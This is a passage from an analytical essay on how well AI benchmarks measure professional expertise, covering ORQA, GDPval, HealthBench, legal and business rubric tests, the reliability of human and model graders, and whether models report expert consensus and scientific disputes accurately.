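Krishnan and colleagues also used models to filter their questions, dropping any that three small models could all answer. Two people inspected a sample of early questions and explained what was wrong with the bad ones, and the researchers tuned the automatic checks to match those judgments. The checks and the people agreed on which questions were good only 67% of the time. Because every answer comes from a quoted source, this disagreement casts more doubt on the relevance and quality of the questions than on the correctness of the answer key.

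The researchers ran 15 models three times on each question, without web access.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.8% |
| o3 | 51.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% |
| Open models | 33.9% to 40.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.3% |

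Random guessing would score 16.7%. When models had to write an answer instead of choosing one, the top three scored between 50.6% and 54.2%, as graded by a majority vote of three model judges. Weighting each occupation by its total wages raised their multiple-choice scores by about four or five points but left their order unchanged. Web search raised multiple-choice scores much more, to between 78% and 80% for the leading models.

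The web results suggest that many of the failures occurred because the models could not recall a document. One question for flight attendants concerns boarding pay at GoJet, a regional airline, when passengers have to leave a delayed plane and board again. The answer is in the airline's agreement with its union. A flight attendant at another airline might not know it either, and one at GoJet could look it up. Krishnan and colleagues compare models only with one another, so their results don't show whether a working professional would score above or below 62%.

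Scores varied widely between occupations. Leading models scored 78% to 80% on questions for healthcare practitioners, but 44% to 46% for installation, maintenance and repair, and 36% to 43% for office and administrative support. GPT-5.4 got every question right for financial managers and every question wrong for actuaries, sheet metal workers, and fish and game wardens.

The benchmark has 480 questions for 116 occupations, or about four per occupation, so the zeros are weak evidence. If GPT-5.4 had a 60% chance of success on every question, it would still miss all four for a given occupation with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. Over 116 occupations, that makes about three zeros, the number Krishnan and colleagues mention for this model. A model that could answer half of all possible questions for actuaries would get zero out of four about 6% of the time. Running each question three times doesn't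 help much, because it adds no new questions.

Krishnan and colleagues call the results for occupations with few questions exploratory. The results for broader groups are more informative. The healthcare score, for example, is based on 52 questions from 13 occupations, and its standard error would be about 6 percentage points if the questions were independent. It is nearly 20 points above the overall score, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance.

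They also compared ORQA with GDPval, which grades longer pieces of professional work. The rank correlation was 0.90, but only five models had scores on both, so the two rankings differ by a single swap of adjacent models. A second comparison, with Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, is better evidence because it covers 11 models, and it gave a correlation of 0.92. But those models range from weak open models to the leading models of the time, which probably inflates the correlation, as it did in Epoch's data.

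ORQA comes closer than academic exams to testing what many occupations require people to know, but Krishnan and colleagues say it measures agreement with a particular authoritative source. This leaves out knowledge that no regulator publishes. An experienced vet, for example, knows not only the exposure limit but also which operating theatre has a leaking mask.

### An exam for people and an exam for models

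Even an exam with a perfect answer key and plenty of questions might not measure models as well as it measures people. A young doctor who passes a written exam on chest pain has usually also examined patients, learned to ask again when an answer makes no sense, and seen what happens when a colleague misses something. The exam tests none of this, but it still helps identify competent doctors because people who learn enough to pass usually acquire these other abilities along the way. A model can learn the answers from text without acquiring them, so even if its score is sound evidence of knowledge, it may be poor evidence of the competence that people with that knowledge usually have.

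Sühr and colleagues state the problem formally. In the simplest model of a test, the score on question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the ability the test is meant to measure, αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, λᵢ shows how strongly the score depends on the ability, and εᵢ is noise. Test makers estimate α and λ from the answers of a particular population. A question about drug doses might have a high λ among medical students, because those who understand pharmacology do much better on it. Among models that have all read the same dosing tables, λ could be close to zero, and the question would then reveal almost nothing about their understanding. Researchers can test for measurement invariance, without which equal scores aren't comparable, by estimating these values separately for people and models and checking whether they differ significantly.

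Sühr and colleagues mostly stress evidence from personality tests. Many of these tests include pairs of statements with opposite meanings, so a model that gives the same answer to everything scores near the middle of the scale, where the human average also lies. Its score looks human but doesn't show that it has a personality. A chemistry exam is harder to pass by accident, so the argument is weaker for tests of knowledge than for tests of personality.

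There is better evidence that models can have one ability but lack another that usually accompanies it in people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four similar prompts. The five best models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Much of that drop is expected, since four independent attempts, each with a 97% chance of success, all succeed about 89% of the time. It is more telling that models that can answer graduate-level questions still miscount mugs. Since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, these errors matter more for a radiologist's work than for a lawyer's.

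A model's score can be useful even if it doesn't mean what a person's score means. If someone claims only that a model can answer graduate-level chemistry questions, a sound chemistry exam tests that directly, without any theory of human ability. Humanity's Last Exam makes a roughly similar claim, that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions but would not by itself show the ability to do research independently. To support a broader claim, researchers can compare models' exam scores with models' work, as test makers originally did for people. The agreement between ORQA and GDPval is an early and rather crude example.

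This reply is convincing for claims about knowledge, but it doesn't justify applying the pass mark to models. A medical board has long experience of people who passed its exam and went on to treat patients, and that experience doesn't carry over to a model with the same score. Until someone has compared models' scores with how well they treat patients, a pass shows that a model can answer the exam questions, but not that it would ask a patient the right questions.

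## Do tests built on professional work come closer?

Some benchmarks replace exam questions with professional work, such as a treatment plan, a contract review or a sales forecast. Graders can't score such work with an answer key, so most benchmark makers use one of two methods. In a pairwise comparison, a professional compares a model's work with another professional's, without knowing which is which, and chooses the better one. In rubric grading, a person or a model judge adds up the points for the criteria the work meets.

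### How a rubric can favour the more dangerous plan

Suppose a specialist writes a rubric for the treatment plan in the invented clinic, and two models each submit a plan. Each plan's score is the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the points available.

| Criterion | Points | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tapers the drug over six months | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gives a safe dose for every month | 10 | 10 | 0 |
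| Orders blood tests to catch a relapse | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Lists symptoms the patient should report | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Says that the evidence is two small trials | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains the plan in plain language | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Says whom to call with questions | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Fits on one page | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 50 | 32 (64%) | 40 (80%) |

Plan A is curt but safe. Plan B is clear and well organised, but a misplaced decimal point gives the patient ten times the intended dose in the third month. Plan B loses 10 points for the mistake but gains 18 for four smaller things that plan A lacks.

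Giving the dose more weight would help. If it were worth 30 points, plan A would score 52 out of 70 (74%) and plan B 40 out of 70 (57%). The specialist could also subtract points for harmful statements. A further penalty of 10 points would lower plan B to 60% on the original rubric, only just behind plan A. The strictest remedy is a gate, which gives zero to any plan with a dangerous error. The specialist has to foresee a mistake to set a weight or penalty for it, whereas a gate can catch an unforeseen mistake, provided the grader notices it.

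Pairwise comparison doesn't require anyone to list the possible mistakes in advance. A specialist who spots the dose will choose plan A, though one who reads quickly may prefer the tidier plan B. But the result is only relative, so one plan would win even if both were unsafe.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test that uses pairwise comparison. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and audio technicians. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.

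People who had worked in these occupations for an average of 14 years wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work and supplied a finished version of each. OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Other professionals then reviewed the tasks. An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete one. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and the headline results come from those 220.

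To grade a model, other experts from the same occupation compared its work with the human version, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The blinding was imperfect because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the text unedited, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

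| Model | Results from | Wins or ties against the human |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

The "wins or ties" measure favors the model. If a model and a professional were equally good and tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% of the comparisons, and the model would score 55%. A score of 50% is therefore slightly below parity. Epoch AI's chart of GDPval results shows only wins by default, so a model equal to the professional would score below 50%. The scores from April 2026 are far enough above parity that the choice of measure hardly matters.

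A win rate also doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a disastrous one. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. They judged the model's work usable but weaker than the human's in nearly half of their ratings, better in 23%, and bad or worse in about 29%. That last group includes the roughly 3% rated catastrophic, a category that covers errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic results would make up nearly 2% of all tasks, and an employer might care more about those than about the rest.

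Presentation affected the results. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on slide presentations and 45% on spreadsheets, but only 14% on plain text. Different occupations produce different kinds of files, so the gap has more than one possible cause. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a longer prompt that told it, among other things, to convert its files to images and look for layout errors. This raised its win rate by five percentage points without changing its professional knowledge. Layout belongs in the test because clients care whether a report is legible, but this means that some of the score reflects formatting rather than legal or financial judgement.

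The paper's estimate of time saved shows how much a model's output still costs the person who receives it. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task in the published set, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If the expert tries the model once and redoes the work whenever it isn't good enough, the expected time is

model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × expert's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. Although the model is 90 times as fast as the expert, the expert finishes only 1.12 times as fast with its help. With GPT-5.5's win rate of 84.9% and the other figures unchanged, the total would be about 175 minutes, most of it spent reviewing, and the expert would finish 2.3 times as fast. The formula leaves out the harm from errors that the reviewer misses. It may also overestimate the time,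 since an expert can often repair a weak draft without starting again.

The most recent results no longer compare models with humans. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs the 220 public tasks and uses model judges to compare the models' work with one another. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first with an Elo rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the order of these three means little. The scale sets one DeepSeek model at 1600. On the usual Elo formula, Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over that model corresponds to winning about 82% of comparisons between the two, but it doesn't show how the work compares with a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested replacing the human baseline with stronger models to keep the test useful. The test does remain useful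 for choosing between models, but it no longer includes the comparison with professionals that made GDPval interesting.

The Remote Labor Index, also from October 2025, set a different standard. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also organised Humanity's Last Exam, collected 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development, and asked human evaluators whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version. The best agent at launch succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The projects were longer than GDPval's tasks and relied more on specialised design software, which partly explains the contrast with GDPval's 47.6%. The 2.5% result predates all the models in the current rankings, so it is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

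### Rubrics in medicine

OpenAI used rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that it released in 2025. The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation, and a model judge checks it against criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, so a harmful statement can cancel out some of the credit for helpful ones. OpenAI's o3 scored 60% when the benchmark launched.

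A successor, HealthBench Professional, has 525 conversations. OpenAI reported these scores in September 2026.

| Model | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |

These scores are adjusted for length. Otherwise, a model could gain points by writing more, because a longer reply has more chances to mention something on the list. But a patient with chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance before reading anything else.

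A score of 63.4% is an average, so it doesn't show how many of the replies were safe or correct. It could come from replies that all missed about a third of the points, or from a mixture of excellent replies and bad ones. It also doesn't show whether the missing points concerned a drug interaction or an explanation that could have been clearer.

The scores also depend on which model grades the replies. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench and GPT-5.4 for HealthBench Professional. Both are older than the models at the top of the table. An older grader can check whether a reply mentions calling an ambulance, but it may be unreliable on a criterion that requires medical judgement.

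### Partial credit and complete answers in law and business

Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, built the legal test that OpenAI cited in November 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* covers 120 private tasks, five in each of 24 areas of legal practice. In one public example, the model receives the contracts of a company up for sale and has to report which ones restrict a change of ownership or a transfer to someone else.

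Three model judges check each report against every criterion, and a judge passes a report only if it meets all of them. A single material hallucination, meaning an error against the source documents serious enough to mislead a reader on a point of substance, reduces the task's score to zero. Artificial Analysis and Harvey added this rule because Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which outputs lawyers preferred.

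| System, at its highest setting | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Muse Spark 1.3 is a real example similar to plan B. It meets more criteria than any other system in the top 15 and would rank first among them on an ordinary rubric. But its reports contain an average of 1.68 misleading errors each, and it ranks tenth when the gate is applied.

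Four out of five reports from the best system failed, but some may still be useful, because one missed criterion is enough to fail a report. A supervising lawyer might add the missing point in a minute, but she would have to find it first, which may mean reading the contracts herself. The percentage of criteria met is a reasonable guide to how good a draft is, but the stricter score is a better guide to whether anyone can send it without checking.

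The gap between partial and complete credit is also large in business. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* introduced *BusinessCaseBench* in July 2026. The benchmark has 615 questions from 238 business school teaching cases, with 8,369 criteria. One question asks for a valuation of a luxury carmaker when it first sells shares to the public. Another asks how to advise a hospital's chief medical officer on promoting an excellent clinician who clashes with the hospital's collaborative culture. The researchers turned the instructors' solutions into checklists of equally weighted items, and a model graded the answers.

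| Model | Criteria met | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.6% | 32.0% |

Most of the remaining errors are gaps in otherwise good answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave incomplete answers to 50.4% of the questions. Its complete answers account for 49.6 of its 88.4 points, and the incomplete ones supply the other 38.8. The incomplete answers therefore met about 77% of their criteria (38.8 / 50.4). With an average of 13.6 criteria per question, a typical incomplete answer missed about three.

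The missing items are also concentrated in some of the answers. If each criterion had an independent 88.4% chance of being met, an answer with 14 criteria would be complete only about 18% of the time (0.884¹⁴), but almost half of the model's answers were complete. At least one of the three models succeeded on more than 93% of the questions, which suggests that together they have much of the knowledge but don't reliably put it into one answer.

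The checklist measures how much of one instructor's solution a model reproduces, so a more complete answer is not necessarily a better one. More than half of the questions are subjective, and teachers use cases partly because students can defend different conclusions. In the hospital case, a model that argues persuasively against the promotion might lose points because the instructor favoured it, or because the model focused on two decisive considerations and ignored twelve minor ones.

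### How reliable are the graders?

GDPval's main results depend on experts, but expert grading is slow and expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. Patwardhan and colleagues compared the two by giving each verdict a number: 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 for the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts is

1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

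so a win and a loss count as zero agreement, and a win and a tie as half. On average, two experts agreed 71% of the time and the automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time.

The five-point difference in agreement could reflect a larger difference in accuracy, because two graders who flipped coins would already agree 50% of the time. Suppose, as a simplified model, that there are no ties, one version really is better in each comparison, and graders make mistakes independently. If an expert is right with probability q, two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 71% of the time, q is about 82%. An automated grader that agrees with such experts 66% of the time would make roughly 25 mistakes in 100 comparisons, compared with 18 for an expert.

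On the same assumptions, a perfect grader would agree with an individual expert 82% of the time. The agreement rate between experts is therefore not an upper limit for an automated grader, although people often treat it as one. The assumptions are doubtful, because experts can disagree without either being mistaken. If one lawyer prefers a short memo and another prefers a thorough one, a grader that always chose the short memo would just be applying a preference too.

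The automated grader agreed with experts most about weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. It agreed with them less about the stronger OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models tend to favour their own writing. To limit this problem, Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different companies in its legal test, and it reports little self-preference.

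Averaging makes a benchmark score more reliable than any single judgment. For the main GDPval results, graders made nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 over the 220 tasks. Over that many comparisons, random mistakes mostly cancel out when two models are compared, although they pull both scores towards 50%. But if all the graders prefer polished documents, more comparisons will make the score more precise without removing that bias.

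In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (March 2026), Song, Zheng and Xu looked for shared tastes of this kind among model judges. They had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score the answers of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. The judges ranked the models almost identically, with correlations of about 0.99, but their scores for individual texts correlated at only 0.72. A leaderboard can therefore be reliable even if a judge's score for a particular memo is unreliable.

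One of the texts was an investor pitch for a Chinese company that planned to sell after-school tutoring. Gemini gave it 9.9 out of 10 and Claude gave it 9.3, both praising its professional style. Neither mentioned that China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021.

Song and colleagues then told the judges to write down relevant knowledge of the subject, consider their possible biases, and create their own rubric before scoring. Claude's evaluation now took the ban into account, and its score fell to 6.5. GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini's score stayed at 9.9. Across the tasks, the average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's texts and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's. By subject, agreement rose in education and academic writing, where professional standards are fairly settled, and fell in literature.

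Song and colleagues conclude that the original agreement came largely from surface features such as fluency and formatting. The tutoring pitch is a convincing example, but the overall drop has another possible cause. The judges shared a checklist in the first round but wrote their own rubrics under the new procedure. In a separate comparison, agreement fell to about 0.24 when the judges wrote rubrics independently, and sharing only the names of the rubric's dimensions restored 62% of total agreement. Some of the drop may therefore come from different rubrics rather than deeper knowledge. The rise in education and academic writing is harder to explain this way and supports the researchers' interpretation. But all these figures measure agreement between models, so they can't show whether the judges' new scores were closer to an expert's.

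*CLExEval* (M., Roy and colleagues, June 2026), a clinical study, compared model judges with medical experts. It collected 142 model outputs on rare diseases that the experts had scored very low, then had four model judges grade the same outputs after giving them the correct diagnosis.

| Judge | Failed outputs it approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.7% |
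| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 100% |

In one case, a model's reasoning contained clues to a blockage at the outlet of the stomach, but its final diagnosis was a blockage in the duodenum, the part of the gut just below. The experts gave this diagnosis zero, while the automated judges gave it full marks. HuatuoGPT, the most lenient judge, is a specialised medical model, so medical training alone evidently doesn't make a judge strict.

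These were weak judges even when the study appeared. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and the other three have only about 8 billion parameters, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for the much stronger judges that current benchmarks use. The test set also contained only failures, so it measures how often a judge is too lenient but not how often it is too harsh. Anyone who uses a model judge can still apply the same method by giving it work that experts have already rejected and counting how much of it passes.

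In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on engineering problems. They planted 60 misstated rules in solutions that still reached the correct answer, and the best of four model judges flagged only about a third. These were exam-style problems, and a wrong rule is unusually hard to spot when the answer is right. But an engineer who signs off a bridge needs the rule to be right too, because a wrong rule that gives the correct answer for one bridge may give a wrong answer for another with different dimensions.

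### What a finished document leaves out

Unlike exams, tests of professional work require the model to read messy files, decide what to include, and produce something a colleague could use. Pairwise comparison can even pick up some tacit knowledge. These tests come closer than any others so far to the second kind of matching in the invented clinic, doing an expert's work.

These tests, however, begin after someone has worked out what needs doing. In one GDPval task, an audio technician has to draw a stage plan for a touring band. The instructions explain that the drummer sings but doesn't use in-ear monitors, that the bass player wants a microphone for talking between songs, and that the loudspeakers should be numbered anticlockwise from stage right. A technician on a real tour has to find out most of this, often by asking musicians who forget to mention it.

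Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this help matters. They cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find particular data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Newer models may handle missing context better, but the standard version of GDPval doesn't test this.

A rubric is also likely to leave out problems that nobody asked about. Suppose a junior lawyer is checking contracts for restrictions on a change of ownership and notices that the company's main patent expired last year. Mentioning this may be the most valuable part of the lawyer's report. A model that mentions it gets no points for doing so unless whoever wrote the rubric had noticed the patent too.

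Tests built on professional work are often designed so that a model can't ask for missing information. In AA-Briefcase, one of the knowledge-work tests that Anthropic reports, agents can't interact with the user and are instructed to record any assumptions they make. Artificial Analysis uses a similar rule for GDPval. This makes the results comparable, because every model works from the same information, but a model gains nothing from recognising that it should stop and ask. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as better at asking focused questions when the answer could change the result, and neither test can show whether it is. HealthBench partly covers this skill, since physicians can award points to a reply that asks about a patient's other medicines. But the test ends with that reply, so the model never has to use the answer.

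Responsibility over time is harder still to test. AA-Briefcase simulates projects that last several weeks, with thousands of files and several linked tasks a week. But the model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier work, and for later weeks it may receive the same standard results as every other model. If it badly overestimates demand in the first week, it can start the second week with someone else's correct forecast. This is sensible for comparing models, because it keeps one early mistake from spoiling all the later scores. A consultant, however, would have to discover the mistake, tell the client, and revise every plan that relied on it.

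Patwardhan and colleagues list many of these limits themselves. GDPval excludes communication between people, work that needs extensive tacit knowledge, and tasks that depend on private data or proprietary software. They can also reasonably defend the precise instructions, because graders judged 89% of the tasks to be about as well specified as real requests. Senior staff do delegate well-defined tasks, particularly to junior colleagues, and GDPval is fairly direct evidence about that kind of delegation. But the senior person has already recognised the problem and chosen the task, and will be held responsible if the result is wrong.

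## Do models report a field's knowledge, doubts and disputes as its experts would?

The patient in the invented clinic may want to know what specialists in general think before she accepts one doctor's plan. A test of whether a model can tell her would score four things: what the field knows (the drug controls the disease), how strong the evidence is (two small trials), how confident specialists are, and how their opinions divide.

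Even checking the content can require a specialist. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists assess a model's answers about the scientists' own papers. One question was how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The model accurately described a real test. The scientist noticed that it had left out an earlier test, the source of most of what the engineers learned, and so had the sequence of events wrong, whereas the model's developer saw only that some detail was missing.

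### What one correct answer hides

Suppose 60% of specialists prefer treatment A, 40% prefer treatment B, and the answer key lists A as correct. Three models estimate what share of specialists would prefer each treatment.

| Model | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Favourite matches the key? | Distance from specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | Yes | 0.40 |
| 2 | 62% | 38% | Yes | 0.02 |
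| 3 | 45% | 55% | No | 0.15 |

The last column is the total variation distance,

D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of specialists who choose option i and qᵢ is the model's estimate of that share. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The key can't separate the first two models, although one reports a unanimous field and the other a divided one. Model 3 gets no credit from the key, yet its picture of the field is much better than model 1's.

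Calculating this distance requires a survey of specialists and an estimate from the model. The direct way to get the estimate is to ask the model what share of specialists would choose A. Some researchers instead ask the model for its own choice several times and count the answers. This measures something else, since a specialist who prefers A would say A every time, even if she thinks some of her colleagues disagree.

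### Reading the same cancer papers

Nobody has settled whether a virus like the one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) used this dispute to compare models with specialists. The researchers chose 24 papers, and three specialists from a group of seven appraised each one. The specialists used a form to judge each paper's reliability, the strength of its evidence, and whether it met various criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family filled in the same form.

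The researchers then added each model to the panel as a fourth member and checked whether agreement fell. It fell with either Gemini model but not with either GPT model, and on multiple-choice questions the GPT models raised it. Gemini 2.5 Pro consistently rated the papers more favourably than the specialists did, so a reader who relied on it would probably overrate the evidence. The GPT result doesn't prove that those models match specialists, because a study of only 24 papers can easily miss a real difference.

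For questions with written answers, the researchers also merged the three specialists' answers into one. The models' answers overlapped more with this merged answer than with individual specialists' answers, which the researchers take as a sign that models combine points that the specialists made separately. That is plausible, since the specialists often made different but compatible points. However, the two overlap scores come from different rubrics, and GPT-5 assigned both, even for its own answers. The researchers also didn't compare a fourth specialist's answers with the merged ones, so the models may have covered the merged answers no better than another specialist would have.

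Members of this panel directly contradicted one another on only four of 336 multiple-choice items, so the study mainly tests content and strength of evidence rather than disputes. The models agreed with one another more than the specialists did, which suggests that even polling several models wouldn't capture the specialists' range of opinion.

### A panel that votes

Every two years, a panel of specialists at the St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Conference votes on questions where the evidence is thin or disputed. In *St. Gallen International Breast Cancer Consensus-Based Clinical Decision Validation*, Pan, Duan and colleagues (2026) put 139 of these questions to DeepSeek-V3, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro. They gave each model two sets of treatment guidelines and asked every question five times.

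| | Panel | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share for the most common answer | 62% | 87% |
| Questions on which that share was at least 80% | 25 | 109 |

The panel's average majority was close to the 60–40 split in the example. DeepSeek-V3's usual answer matched the panel's favourite on 63% of the questions, and the other two models did about as well. Many of DeepSeek-V3's misses were on close votes. The favourite averaged 66% of the vote where the model's answer matched it, and the published figures imply about 56% where it didn't.

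For the 37 questions with two options, Pan and colleagues calculated the same distance as in the example. The median was 0.30 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.24 for ChatGPT-4o and 0.22 for Gemini. Part of this distance is noise, because with five answers, shares can only change in steps of 20 percentage points. Even if a model's answers followed a 60–40 split in the long run, a set of five would differ from it by 0.17 on average.

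Pan and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3's consistency as an advantage. It probably is for a tool that recommends treatments, but it would badly mislead a doctor who took it as a sign that specialists agree. The researchers never asked the models to estimate the panel's vote, so the answers may understate what the models could report about the panel's divisions.

Other fields have less agreement and no regular vote. Life cycle assessment (LCA) estimates a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal, and its results depend heavily on where the analyst draws the boundaries. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for bioenergy that range from −56 to 163 grams of CO₂ equivalent per megajoule. For the study, 17 practitioners reviewed answers from 11 models and judged 37% of the answers inaccurate or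 misleading. Some of these may have been defensible answers that rested on assumptions the reviewer didn't share. The study can't show how many, because it has only 168 reviews for 242 possible answers (11 models on 22 tasks).

### Forty years of argument about superconductors

High-temperature superconductors carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory can't account for. Physicists have argued about the cause since these materials were discovered in 1986. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI systems on 67 questions about the copper-based materials in this group. Twelve specialists wrote the questions and graded the answers without knowing which system had written each one. One criterion was balance, meaning that an answer should present several perspectives when the community disagrees.

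NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user supplies, gave the most balanced answers. It had 1,726 experimental papers and an instruction to summarise the major points of view. A custom system with the same papers and a similar instruction did not clearly beat ChatGPT or Gemini on this measure, so the papers and such an instruction don't guarantee a clear improvement. The specialists thought NotebookLM sometimes gave competing viewpoints too much emphasis. Devoting half an answer to a view held by 2% of physicists, for example, would also misrepresent the field.

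The specialists found that the systems confused speculation with accepted consensus while sounding authoritative. Some answers cited early evidence for one theory of how electrons pair up but not the later work that had revised it, even though the collection included that work. The best answers to a question about the evidence for one popular theory covered only a few of the ten points the specialists expected. The systems date from late 2024, and several of the specialists have noticed improvements in how newer models handle text. The errors still show why a test should check how old and how widely accepted a claim is, as well as whether it appears in the literature.

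In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) tried to map the range of opinion on superconductivity from the field's papers. GPT-5 mini scored about 18,000 highly cited papers from 0 to 5 on how strongly they supported each of nine possible mechanisms. Of these papers, 5,446 supported at least one. The most common mechanisms were magnetic fluctuations, crystal vibrations (which explain ordinary superconductors) and strong interactions between electrons.

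The scores changed little when Cheng and colleagues reworded the instructions. Switching to other OpenAI models changed them more but largely preserved the ranking. This shows that the method is stable, but not that it is accurate, and they didn't compare its results with a poll of physicists. The method also counts papers rather than people, so a physicist with 50 papers on one mechanism counts 50 times, and the papers of one who later abandoned it still count in its favour. The map is a good guide to what physicists have published, but a less certain guide to what they now believe.

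### Summaries that lose the limits of a study

A model can misreport a field by misreporting individual papers. Suppose one of the two trials in the invented clinic found that "patients who tapered the drug relapsed less often". If the model summarizes this as "tapering prevents relapse", it turns a result about some patients into a rule for everyone.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, checked 4,900 summaries by ten models for generalised conclusions. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it dropped the limits on who the result applied to, moved from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. Such conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number of summaries rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies.

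They also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with experts' summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a generalised conclusion, while the experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but Claude models did well throughout, so the problem isn't inevitable when models summarise.

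Some of these changes are harmless. "The drug reduces pain" may be true even if the abstract had "reduced". Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether other research justified the broader claim. That is the right test for fidelity, though a change of tense matters much less than an invented recommendation. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

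### How far should new evidence move an opinion?

Experts also differ from novices in how much weight they give a new result. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests this in language models using biological hypotheses, for example that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in one type of cancer cell. The model receives up to 16 related experimental results and states the probability that the hypothesis is true.

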